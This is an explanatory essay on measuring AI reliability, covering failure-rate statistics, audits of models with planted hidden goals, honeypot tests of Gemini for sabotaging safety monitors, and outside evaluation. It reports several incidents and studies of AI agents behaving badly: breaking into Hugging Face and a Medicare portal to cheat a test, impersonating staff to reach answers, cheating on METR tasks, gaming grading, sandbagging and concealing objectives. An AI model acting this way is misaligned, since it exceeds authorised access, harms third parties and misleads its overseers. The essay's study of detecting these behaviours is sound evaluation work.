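Engineers faced the same difficulty with aircraft and nuclear plants long before driverless cars. A common target for the computers that control an airliner is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could demonstrate this by testing. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers running in parallel.

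Butler and Finelli argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program, and letting the versions vote, does not remove the need for long testing. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will rarely fail together, but the independence itself needs evidence. Experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and measuring a very low rate of shared failures would take as long as testing the whole system.

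In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the limit in a form that is easier to remember. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, they considered someone who starts with almost no opinion about a system's failure rate, λ, and then sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the probability density for λ after the run is

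*t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀)

The chance of surviving a further time *t* at a given rate is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over all possible rates gives

*P*(no failure during *t*) = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through another year. It has a 95 percent chance of getting through the next *t*₀/19, which is about 19 days. Being 95 percent sure of a failure-free year requires a record of 19 years without a failure.

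This assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, so the system's real prospects may be worse. They may also be better, because people usually know more about a system than how long it has run. Littlewood and Strigini argued that anyone claiming much more than the record supports needs another source for the extra confidence.

### Letting other evidence count

Bayesian statistics can do that by combining the record with a judgement of how plausible each failure rate was beforehand. But few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible rate, and a small change in the tail of the prior distribution can change the answer a lot.

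Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in a million." Many probability distributions for the failure rate fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, develops this approach.

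Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at most ε. After *n* cases without a failure, the assessor wants to know how confident to be that the rate is at most *b*, a weaker limit than ε. The worst distribution puts all of the θ at exactly ε, where a clean record is least likely among the good rates, and all of the rest just above *b*, where a clean record is most likely among the bad ones. The resulting confidence is

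θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Take the claim that an assistant misreports its tool use in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations. The table shows how many conversations without a failure would raise the assessor's confidence in that claim to 95 percent:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Failure-free conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
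| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

Without any prior evidence, the usual calculation requires about 300,000. Moderate initial confidence therefore doesn't reduce the requirement, because the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor has not stated. Strong confidence reduces it a lot, but this is dangerous because, as the last row shows, an assessor who is already 95 percent sure needs no record. The initial figure therefore has to come from real evidence.

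For a driverless car, some of the evidence might come from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Choosing a value for θ based on such a result still takes judgement.

If the assessor has said nothing about failure rates below 1 in a million, the method's worst distribution puts no probability there, so no amount of failure-free use can support a claim of 1 in 10 million.

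### A new model every few months

Frontier models accumulate exposure far faster than aircraft do. An assistant with 10 million conversations a day would have 900 million in three months. If no failures were observed in that time, and people would have noticed every one, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 300 million. If people would have noticed only 1 failure in 50, the bound would be about 1 in 6 million. Both bounds are far higher than the rate of 1 in 365 billion required in the earlier example, where one catastrophe in a century was acceptable.

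Waiting for a longer record of use doesn't help much, because the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, with another version in between. Strictly speaking, the count of uses starts again with each new version, as it does after a repair in the middle of a test.

Discarding the old record completely seems too harsh when a new version closely resembles the old one. Suppose that the old version had 3 million conversations without a failure, so that the developer is 95 percent confident that its failure rate was at most 1 in a million. Suppose also that the developer is 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse. The chance that both are true is at least

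0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85

whether or not the two judgements are independent. Using 0.85 as θ, the new version needs about 134,000 failure-free conversations to support a claim of 1 in 100,000, less than half the usual number.

The 90 percent confidence that the new version is no worse is hard to justify. An engineer can often say exactly what has changed in a mechanical part and why it should be an improvement, but nobody can do that for a retrained network. A new version can also behave worse, as when the measured rate of lying about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. If the developer is only 50 percent confident that the new version is no worse, θ falls to 0.45, and the new version needs about 349,000 conversations, with no reduction for the old record.

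People use an agent differently as it becomes more capable, giving it longer tasks and more access. A year of accurate answers about travel bookings is weak evidence that it will manage a company's servers reliably.

### Failures that surface months later

Agents can also fail where nobody is watching. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in early July 2026 an OpenAI agent spent days inside the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in a failed attempt to cheat on an internal test. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out until Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. Until then, OpenAI's record of the test would have shown no break-in.

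OpenAI then began searching its logs from earlier in the year, and outsiders searched the web. In September, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that OpenAI's agents had been posting messages on an obscure German wiki. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported traces on a dozen more websites. The researchers believed that these agents were different from those that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged that their incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

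By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In one case from June, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the government learned of the breach only in September. An assessment of the agents in July based on publicly known failures would have missed most of these cases.

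Driverless cars are very different in this respect. NHTSA (2026) records that when a Waymo hit a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the formal report five days later. The EU's AI Act also sets short reporting deadlines for the most capable general-purpose models, 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe, but no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). These deadlines help only if the company knows that an incident has happened.

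Delays in discovering failures matter more when each version of a model is used only briefly. Suppose that failures occur at a steady rate and that the time taken to discover each one is exponentially distributed with a mean of three months. After three months of use, people would know about only 37 percent of the failures so far. A clean record at that point would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 8/*n* instead of 3/*n*, even if every failure were eventually discovered.

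The number 19 is not an error rate either, because it doesn't account for how many tasks the agents ran. It also depends on how hard people looked, since the search began after the Hugging Face breach. The same problem affects lists that cover several companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's safety reports and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects what each company chose to publish more than how often its models misbehaved, and a company that disclosed nothing would appear to have the best record.

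When two groups search separately for incidents, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. Suppose a company's monitors find 12 incidents, outside researchers find 8, and 4 are on both lists. The monitors then caught half of what the researchers found. If they also caught half of all incidents, there were about 24, of which 8 are on neither list. This estimate is usually too low, because incidents that are easy for one group to find tend to be easy for the other, and an agent that hides evidence of its actions may escape both.

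## Searching for failures on purpose

Waiting for failures to turn up in ordinary use is slow, and somebody may get hurt first. Testers can look for them instead. Adversarial validation is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails, and people who do this to AI models usually call it red-teaming or auditing. (Machine-learning engineers also use the name for an unrelated technique that compares training data with test data.)

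One confirmed failure proves that the system can fail in that way, however many attempts it took. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the system may have no such fault or the searchers may have missed it. To tell these apart, we need to know how often the same searchers find a fault when there is one.

### Why a search doesn't give an error rate

To find failures, testers pick the cases most likely to cause them, rather than drawing cases at random as they would to estimate an error rate. When the system nearly fails on a case, they try variations on it.

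Suppose red-teamers write 500 messages and the assistant misreports its tool use in response to 50 of them. This 10 percent failure rate depends on the red-teamers' skill, and it would probably rise if they spent another week on their best ideas. Adding their messages to a random sample of 300,000 ordinary conversations without failures would give an apparent failure rate of about 1 in 6,000. Conversely, a developer could cheat by adding half a million unsuccessful attacks to the same sample, which would make the upper confidence bound look much lower without adding any ordinary conversations.

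Google DeepMind's tests show how much the measured failure rate depends on how testers search. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) had an AI auditor simulate 17 work situations that gave Google's Gemini models a reason to sabotage something. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs. According to DeepMind's summary, *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies*, the rate rose to as much as 8 percent when the auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour instead of just watching. The rate fell close to zero when the researchers made the situations more realistic and removed the nudges toward misbehaviour. None of these figures estimates how often Gemini sabotages real work, because the researchers chose all 17 situations to tempt the models.

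Comparing two systems by how often attacks on them succeed has the same weakness. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that such comparisons rarely meet the conditions for validity. If one team attacks model A and a better team attacks model B, the difference in success rates may only reflect the teams' skill.

### Setting up the search

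The testers should first write down what counts as finding a fault. For *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers gave some models a hidden preference and ran 30 separate sessions with an AI auditor on each. A session counted as a success only if the final report named the actual preference, such as "preference for owls", rather than just saying that the model seemed biased. The auditor knew it was looking for some kind of bias, but it wasn't told the topic or even a nearby category such as animals. Its success rate therefore applies to auditors with the same hint, and an auditor who had to consider every possible kind of fault would probably do worse.

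The searchers' access needs to be defined just as precisely. They may only be able to converse with the model, or they may also have its internal values and training data. They also need a fixed amount of time, since a search that can stop at any point has no definite power to find failures. Incentives are harder to get right. An employee who expects the company to release the model next week has a reason to stop early, so it seems better to pay searchers for each confirmed failure and let someone else decide when the search is over.

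Searchers naturally report the attempts that cause failures, but a search that finds none is evidence of reliability only if they also record what they tried, for how long and with which tools.

Finally, the testers should plant known faults and count how many the searchers find. For a language model, they train some copies to misbehave in a particular way, mix them with clean copies, and give them to the searchers without saying which are which. The results give the search's sensitivity and false positive rate. The searchers should have the same access, time and instructions as in the real search.

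Software engineers do something similar to test their checks. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which researchers planted defects to see whether automatic checks would stop a false claim from passing as proved. In the six classes of attack with simple counts, the checks stopped 47 of 61 planted defects, or 77 percent. They stopped all 39 defects of one kind but none of the seven of another, which were tests that could never fail. After the researchers fixed the checks, the checks stopped every defect they had missed. But the researchers knew about those defects when they made the repairs, so measuring the new sensitivity properly would take a fresh set.

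### Fifty-six models with something to hide

The best-known experiment of this kind with a language model is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal that it had this objective. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

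Three out of four teams succeeded, but with so few teams, the lower 95 percent confidence bound on the success rate is only 25 percent. There was also only one model and one hidden objective, so the result indicates how often teams like these would find that objective. We can infer very little from it about how many other objectives they would find, just as we learn little about other prompts by running one prompt four times.

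In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used ten models but only one team of auditors, and they caution that the experiment was too small to estimate a detection rate. They couldn't simply repeat it, because auditors who have learned the answers are no longer blind. Several detection methods looked promising afterwards, when the researchers knew which models were deliberately underperforming. Taylor and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

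Sheshadri and colleagues got round the shortage of auditors by using an AI agent, which can start again with no memory of the answers. They planted 14 behaviours in the freely available model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were easy to notice, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in particular contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to admit to the behaviour. This made 56 models, one for each combination.

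The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the results:

| What the investigator could use | Runs that identified the behaviour |
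|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied prompts (three versions) | 51.6–58.0% |

Extra access didn't always help. The honesty tool often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those. In another configuration, the investigator never used the extra tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A report that listed only the available tools would have made the search look much more thorough than it was.

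Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for ordinary flattery.

The success rate depended heavily on the fault as well as the tools. With chat alone, the investigator identified a model's strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. With Petri's results, it identified the concern for animals in 37 runs and the habit of agreeing in 41. In ordinary chat, it rarely found that a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. With one of the tools that generate varied prompts, it found this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model's training.

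The tools' success also depended on how the models had been trained. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. The hardest group had been trained on example conversations and then with a method that explicitly penalised confessions. In that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tested a search only on the easiest group would have expected more than twice the success rate it achieved on the hardest.

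All of these rates may overstate how often an investigator would find real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they trained each behaviour in deliberately and narrowly, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that arises by accident in ordinary training. The investigator also knew that every model had something to find, just as the firearms examiners knew that the right gun was always among the options. The main experiment included no clean models, so there is no false positive rate. An investigator with ten guesses could also name nine faults that didn't exist and still succeed. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a design that is better in this respect, in which auditors examined both honest and sabotaged research without knowing which they had.

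A low success rate can also mean that the fault was never there. Another group of researchers checked 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama, before using them in an experiment. The requirements, registered in advance, were that a model show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed, according to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). If the other six had no fault at all, a perfect auditor would have appeared to find only 54 percent of the planted faults. Those six may just have had weaker versions of the behaviour, but testers should still confirm that a fault exists before counting it as missed.

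### What a clean search is worth

Suppose that we initially think there is a probability π that a model has a hidden fault of a certain kind. Searchers with sensitivity *s* look for it and find nothing. We also assume that they never raise a false alarm, which is reasonable if they have to reproduce every failure before reporting it. There are two ways to get a clean search. The model may have a fault that the searchers missed, with probability π(1 − *s*), or it may have no fault, with probability 1 − π. The probability that a fault remains is therefore

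π(1 − *s*) / [π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)]

If π is 10 percent and the searchers found 8 of 10 planted faults, so that *s* is about 80 percent, this gives

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90) = 2.2 percent

But ten planted faults are a small sample. The lower confidence bound on the sensitivity is about 49 percent, which would leave a 5.3 percent chance of a hidden fault. The table also includes the best overall success rate from AuditBench and the average for its hardest group of models:

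| Sensitivity of the search | Chance of a hidden fault after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 80% (8 of 10 planted faults) | 2.2% |
| 58% (best AuditBench tool) | 4.5% |
| 49% (lower bound for 8 of 10) | 5.3% |
| 22% (hardest AuditBench models) | 8.0% |
| 10% (real faults much harder to find) | 9.1% |

In the last row, the search has changed almost nothing. Planting more faults doesn't protect against this. If the searchers found 80 of 100 instead of 8 of 10, the lower bound on their sensitivity would rise from 49 to about 72 percent, but only for faults like the planted ones. The sensitivity that matters is an average over the faults the model might really have, and nobody has a list of those. But testers can plant faults of very different kinds, including some they expect searchers to miss, and report the sensitivity for each kind.

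To lower the chance of a hidden fault from 10 percent to 1 percent, a search needs a sensitivity of about 91 percent. To demonstrate that sensitivity with 95 percent confidence, the searchers would have to find 32 out of 32 planted faults. None of the AuditBench tools came close to this on average.

The starting probability matters as much. If we first think the model is as likely as not to have a fault, a clean search with 80 percent sensitivity leaves a 17 percent chance that it has one. As with a clean record of use, the starting probability has to come from evidence.

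A second search helps if it catches faults the first one missed. If two independent searches with 80 percent sensitivity both found nothing, the chance of a fault would fall from 10 percent to 0.4 percent. It would be 2.2 percent, the same as after one search, if the second search missed exactly the same faults as the first. In AuditBench, the investigator with Petri's results did slightly worse overall than the one with chat alone, but was much better at finding some behaviours. Using both methods is therefore likely to be more useful than using the better one twice.

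### Giving risky cases more weight

A search can show that a rare failure exists, but a developer may also want to know how rare it is. A random sample large enough to measure the rate may be impossible to collect. There are two ways to learn more about the rate from fewer cases, and each requires an extra assumption.

Weighted sampling, or importance sampling, deliberately oversamples risky cases and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a coding agent can delete files, and users ask it to tidy up a folder in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations. Most wrongful deletions probably happen in those conversations, but a random sample of 100,000 conversations would include only about 100 of them. The testers therefore sample 50,000 conversations about tidying up and 50,000 others.

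Each case then gets a weight, equal to its group's share of real conversations divided by its share of the test. For the risky group, this is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and for the rest it is 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the agent wrongly deletes something in 20 of the risky conversations and none of the others, then

estimated failure rate = (20 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 100,000 = 1 in 2.5 million

Without the weights, the rate would appear to be 20 in 100,000, or 1 in 5,000, which is 500 times too high. The method finds failures that a plain random sample of the same size would most likely have missed entirely.

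However, the testers are assuming that the other conversations are nearly free of failures. By the rule of three, even if they checked 50,000 of those conversations and found no failures, the failure rate could still be 3 in 50,000. Since these conversations make up nearly all real use, the overall rate could be as high as about 1 in 17,000, which is 150 times the estimate. The testers would need some other reason to think these conversations are safe. The best reason would be that the agent has no access to files in them. A guess about where failures are likely would be much weaker, since unexpected failures are by definition somewhere else.

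### Extrapolating from the worst cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces a failure. Even a prompt that a model nearly always handles safely may have a small chance of producing one. Measuring this probability, instead of just recording a pass or fail, lets testers see how close the worst prompts came to causing a failure.

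If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. Some prompts are also much more likely to cause a failure than others, and a larger set is likely to include a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that if *p* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts, −log *p* falls by roughly the same factor each time *n* is multiplied by ten.

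With invented numbers, suppose that testers try 1,000 prompts. The tenth worst, which is roughly what they would expect as the worst of 100, has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶. The worst of all has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 has therefore multiplied the exponent by two thirds, and if this continues, the forecast is:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the worst prompt causes a failure |
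|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The actual method fits a straight line to the ten worst prompts. It converts each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and assumes that in the tail

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

where the data determine *a* and *b*. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and this line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

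Running a prompt a million times to measure a one-in-a-million probability would defeat the purpose. For most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the chance of one particular harmful answer from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. This is quick, but it leaves out every other harmful answer the model might give.

They tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions (the models before they were trained to act as assistants). They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve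 to all the requests instead of just the worst ones. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If the same forecasts produced both figures, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the worst of 90,000 requests depends partly on luck. A line through ten points is also sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test.

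The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in real use, and that the worst cases continue the trend of the less bad ones. The second assumption is reasonable when failure becomes gradually more likely as prompts get worse. It would fail for a model that behaved perfectly except when a message contained one particular phrase. The ten worst prompts in an ordinary test would show no sign of this fault, so the forecast would underestimate the risk.

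### Tempting Gemini to sabotage its monitors

In the spring of 2026, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models for one serious failure, sabotage, by adapting honeypots, the decoy systems that computer security specialists use to attract and catch attackers. Researchers gave Gemini ordinary-looking coding tasks in the software the company actually uses for safety research, including programs that monitor models like Gemini. Gemini could have weakened those programs to escape supervision, but nothing in the assigned work gave it a reason to.

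*Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* found that none of the three Gemini models schemed unless a prompt encouraged it to. To check that the tests could detect scheming, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, or encouraged it to think about its situation and act on its own initiative. With these prompts, it sabotaged the work more often in every honeypot. The tests can therefore detect at least one kind of scheming, which makes the clean result much more informative.

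A prompted schemer may be easy to catch, though. *AutoHoney* reports that models schemed substantially in similar honeypots in four working codebases, even for goals as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils. Having a goal mattered more than what the goal was. This suggests that the models were partly playing an assigned role. A model that had acquired its own aims in training might be more careful about when to act on them. The check also has to be repeated for each model. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview often ignored the planted goals, so a clean result from a prompted copy of it would not have shown whether the honeypots worked.

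In October 2026, Dragan and Popa reported that Google's newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The lack of sabotage in the tests is decent evidence that Argon doesn't readily sabotage monitoring when given this kind of opportunity. How much it should lower the estimated chance that Argon would ever do so depends on how well the tests would detect whatever form of scheming Argon might have, and on whether Argon recognised them as tests.

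The number of different situations tested also limits what such a result can show. Suppose a developer builds 30 honeypots and runs each 100 times without seeing sabotage. In the worst case, the repeated runs add no evidence, and the model could still commit sabotage in up to 9.5 percent of situations like these. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar warning about its sabotage tests, which cover a limited number of scenarios.

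A clean result also applies only to the failure the testers were looking for. In November, a month after Google's announcement, the safety company Trajectory Labs told about 40 Argon agents to obtain official answers to mathematics questions that didn't exist, and never to give up. The agents began trying to get into the real website of Epoch AI, the non-profit that runs the benchmark involved, and some of their messages impersonated its staff, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026). The agents kept trying after the testers moved the exercise to a copy of the site.

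This is consistent with Google's result, because breaking into someone else's website is a different failure from sabotaging a safety monitor. The instructions were extreme, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often Argon would do this for an ordinary customer. But it proves that Argon can behave this way, so any claim that the model never attempts unauthorised access is false.

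## Who runs the tests and who can check them

Google built the honeypots used to test Gemini, and OpenAI made and scored the forecasts of its own models' misbehaviour. This would matter even if both companies were honest. Every test involves choices, such as which cases to include, how to score refusals and when to stop searching, and people who want to release a product may favour the convenient option without noticing. Three of PCAST's six criteria guard against this bias: testers with no stake in the outcome, open data and software, and replication by separate groups.

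### Laboratories that work for the police

Many American crime laboratories belong to a police force or another law enforcement agency, so their examiners work for one side in the cases they analyse. The 2009 National Academy of Sciences report recommended removing public laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors, but few places have done so. Houston is the best-known exception. The city's police closed the DNA section of their laboratory in 2002 after an outside audit. In 2014 an independent public body, the Houston Forensic Science Center, took over the city's forensic work. The center's independence may have made it easier to start blind testing.

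A laboratory can also have a financial stake in the outcome of a case. Under North Carolina law, if the state crime laboratory analysed evidence in a case, the court normally charges the defendant $600 to support the laboratory after a conviction, but not after an acquittal.

Accreditation is the usual answer to worries like these. An outside body inspects the laboratory against an international standard and checks that it has written procedures, trained staff, maintained equipment and regular proficiency tests. This is useful, but it mainly shows that a laboratory follows its own procedures, not that the procedures give right answers, and the proficiency tests are often easy. The FBI Laboratory was already accredited when its examiners made the false match in the Madrid case.

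The research has similar weaknesses. FBI scientists helped run the 2011 fingerprint study, although the bureau depends on fingerprint evidence. But enough of the data was public for Hendricks and Neumann to reanalyse it, while gaps in the Ames II data limited what Khan and Carriquiry could check. Open data can therefore partly offset a researcher's stake in the results, though it can't reveal cases the researchers never included. Independent replication is harder to get. Some of the same people worked on the 2011 study and its 2025 follow-up, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would have been.

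### The source code in *State v. Pickett*

TrueAllele and STRmix, the best-known programs for analysing DNA mixtures, calculate how strongly the DNA supports the claim that a suspect contributed to the mixture. PCAST noted that the programs' developers had carried out most of the validation studies themselves, and asked for more studies by others. It also mentioned a New York murder case in which the two programs reached different conclusions about the same evidence.

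A dispute over the DNA-analysis software TrueAllele led to one of the most important American rulings on access to forensic software. Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Corey Pickett with murder after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Police had recovered guns and a ski mask, and TrueAllele's analysis linked DNA on them to Pickett. At a hearing on whether the software was reliable enough for court, the prosecution's expert was Mark Perlin, whose company, Cybergenetics, developed and sold it.

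The defence asked for the source code so that its own experts could check whether the program did what Perlin claimed. Cybergenetics considered the code a trade secret. It offered an inspection, but reviewers could take only handwritten notes and would owe $1 million if they broke the agreement. Perlin also argued that reading the code was pointless. It had about 170,000 lines, and at ten lines an hour a reviewer would need about eight and a half working years. The prosecution relied instead on dozens of validation studies, and the trial judge refused the defence's request.

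In February 2021, the appeals court reversed that decision. It held that defendants who show a specific need must get access to the code and to records of its testing, faults and changes, under a court order that protects the company's secrets. The judges pointed to errors found in other programs, including a coding fault in STRmix that affected 60 cases in Queensland, Australia. They sent the case back without deciding whether TrueAllele was reliable, so that the hearing could continue with the defence's experts able to examine the code.

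The prosecution essentially argued for black-box testing, on the grounds that no one should need to read a program that gives the right answer for mixtures whose contributors are known. This argument is good for the kinds of mixtures in the studies, but much weaker for a fault that appears only with unusual inputs, like the one that destroyed Ariane 5. A defendant who has only the developer's studies also has to trust the developer's choice of mixtures.

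A defence expert would learn far less from reading a neural network's parameters than from reading TrueAllele's code. Outsiders checking claims about a language model would learn more by running the exact version on their own cases and by seeing the developer's test data, grader instructions and logs.

### How American judges decide

The *Pickett* hearing applied a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), under which a judge asks whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept a method. The Supreme Court gave federal judges a broader test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Judges should consider five factors, none of them compulsory: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

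Rule 702 now contains the main requirements for expert testimony. The testimony must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied. PCAST based its two kinds of validity on the last two requirements, reliable methods and reliable application. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that a 2023 amendment spelled out the standard of proof because many courts had been leaving doubts about these requirements to the jury. The side offering the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met.

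These tests work only as well as judges apply them. In *Baines*, the judge admitted the fingerprint evidence even though the error rate the FBI witness gave was unsupported. The *Daubert* factors direct judges to ask about error rates but don't require that someone without a stake measured them.

### Rule 707 and evidence without an expert

AI output can also reach a court without an expert witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program and has no idea how it works. Rule 702 is about expert witnesses, so it doesn't clearly apply. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony.

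A few commenters thought a rule was premature because there was no problem yet to solve. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted separate requirements for AI evidence, but then the same output would face a different standard depending on whether an expert testified.

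Commenters disagreed over whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to vouch for it. Some said it never should be, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough to show that a system was reliable.

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule yet and worked on a new draft. It would cover "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, and would require the party offering the evidence to warn the other side. An expert would ordinarily have "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

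That wording fits neural networks badly. If judges took it to require a step-by-step explanation, the rule would exclude nearly every modern system, because no expert could give one. If they accepted an expert's account of how the system performed in tests, their decision would rest mainly on the tests, so it would matter a great deal who had run them. The draft does not require the testers to be independent or give the other side a right to run its own tests. Rule 707 is still a draft and does not bind any court. The committee planned further study of it and of deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images, with a conference in October 2026.

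### What outside evaluators can see and publish

No court has to approve a frontier model before its release. Outside evaluation depends mostly on agreements between developers and a few specialist organisations. One of the most prominent is METR, a nonprofit that accepts no money from AI companies but discloses that it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements that cover even the outputs of unreleased models, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. OpenAI offers to pay them but never makes payment depend on the result, whereas North Carolina sometimes does so with its crime laboratory.

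When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, it could read the model's raw written reasoning as well as its answers. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three estimates and considered none robust. A company that wanted an impressive or a reassuring number could have published only the one that suited it.

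OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve that report. METR did not change its conclusions in response, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. According to METR (2025), the only material edit that OpenAI had requested to an earlier review removed a reference to an unpublished draft. These interventions are small, but readers have only METR's account of them.

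In early 2026, METR negotiated better terms for a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company shared its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning with METR, and none had the right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down.

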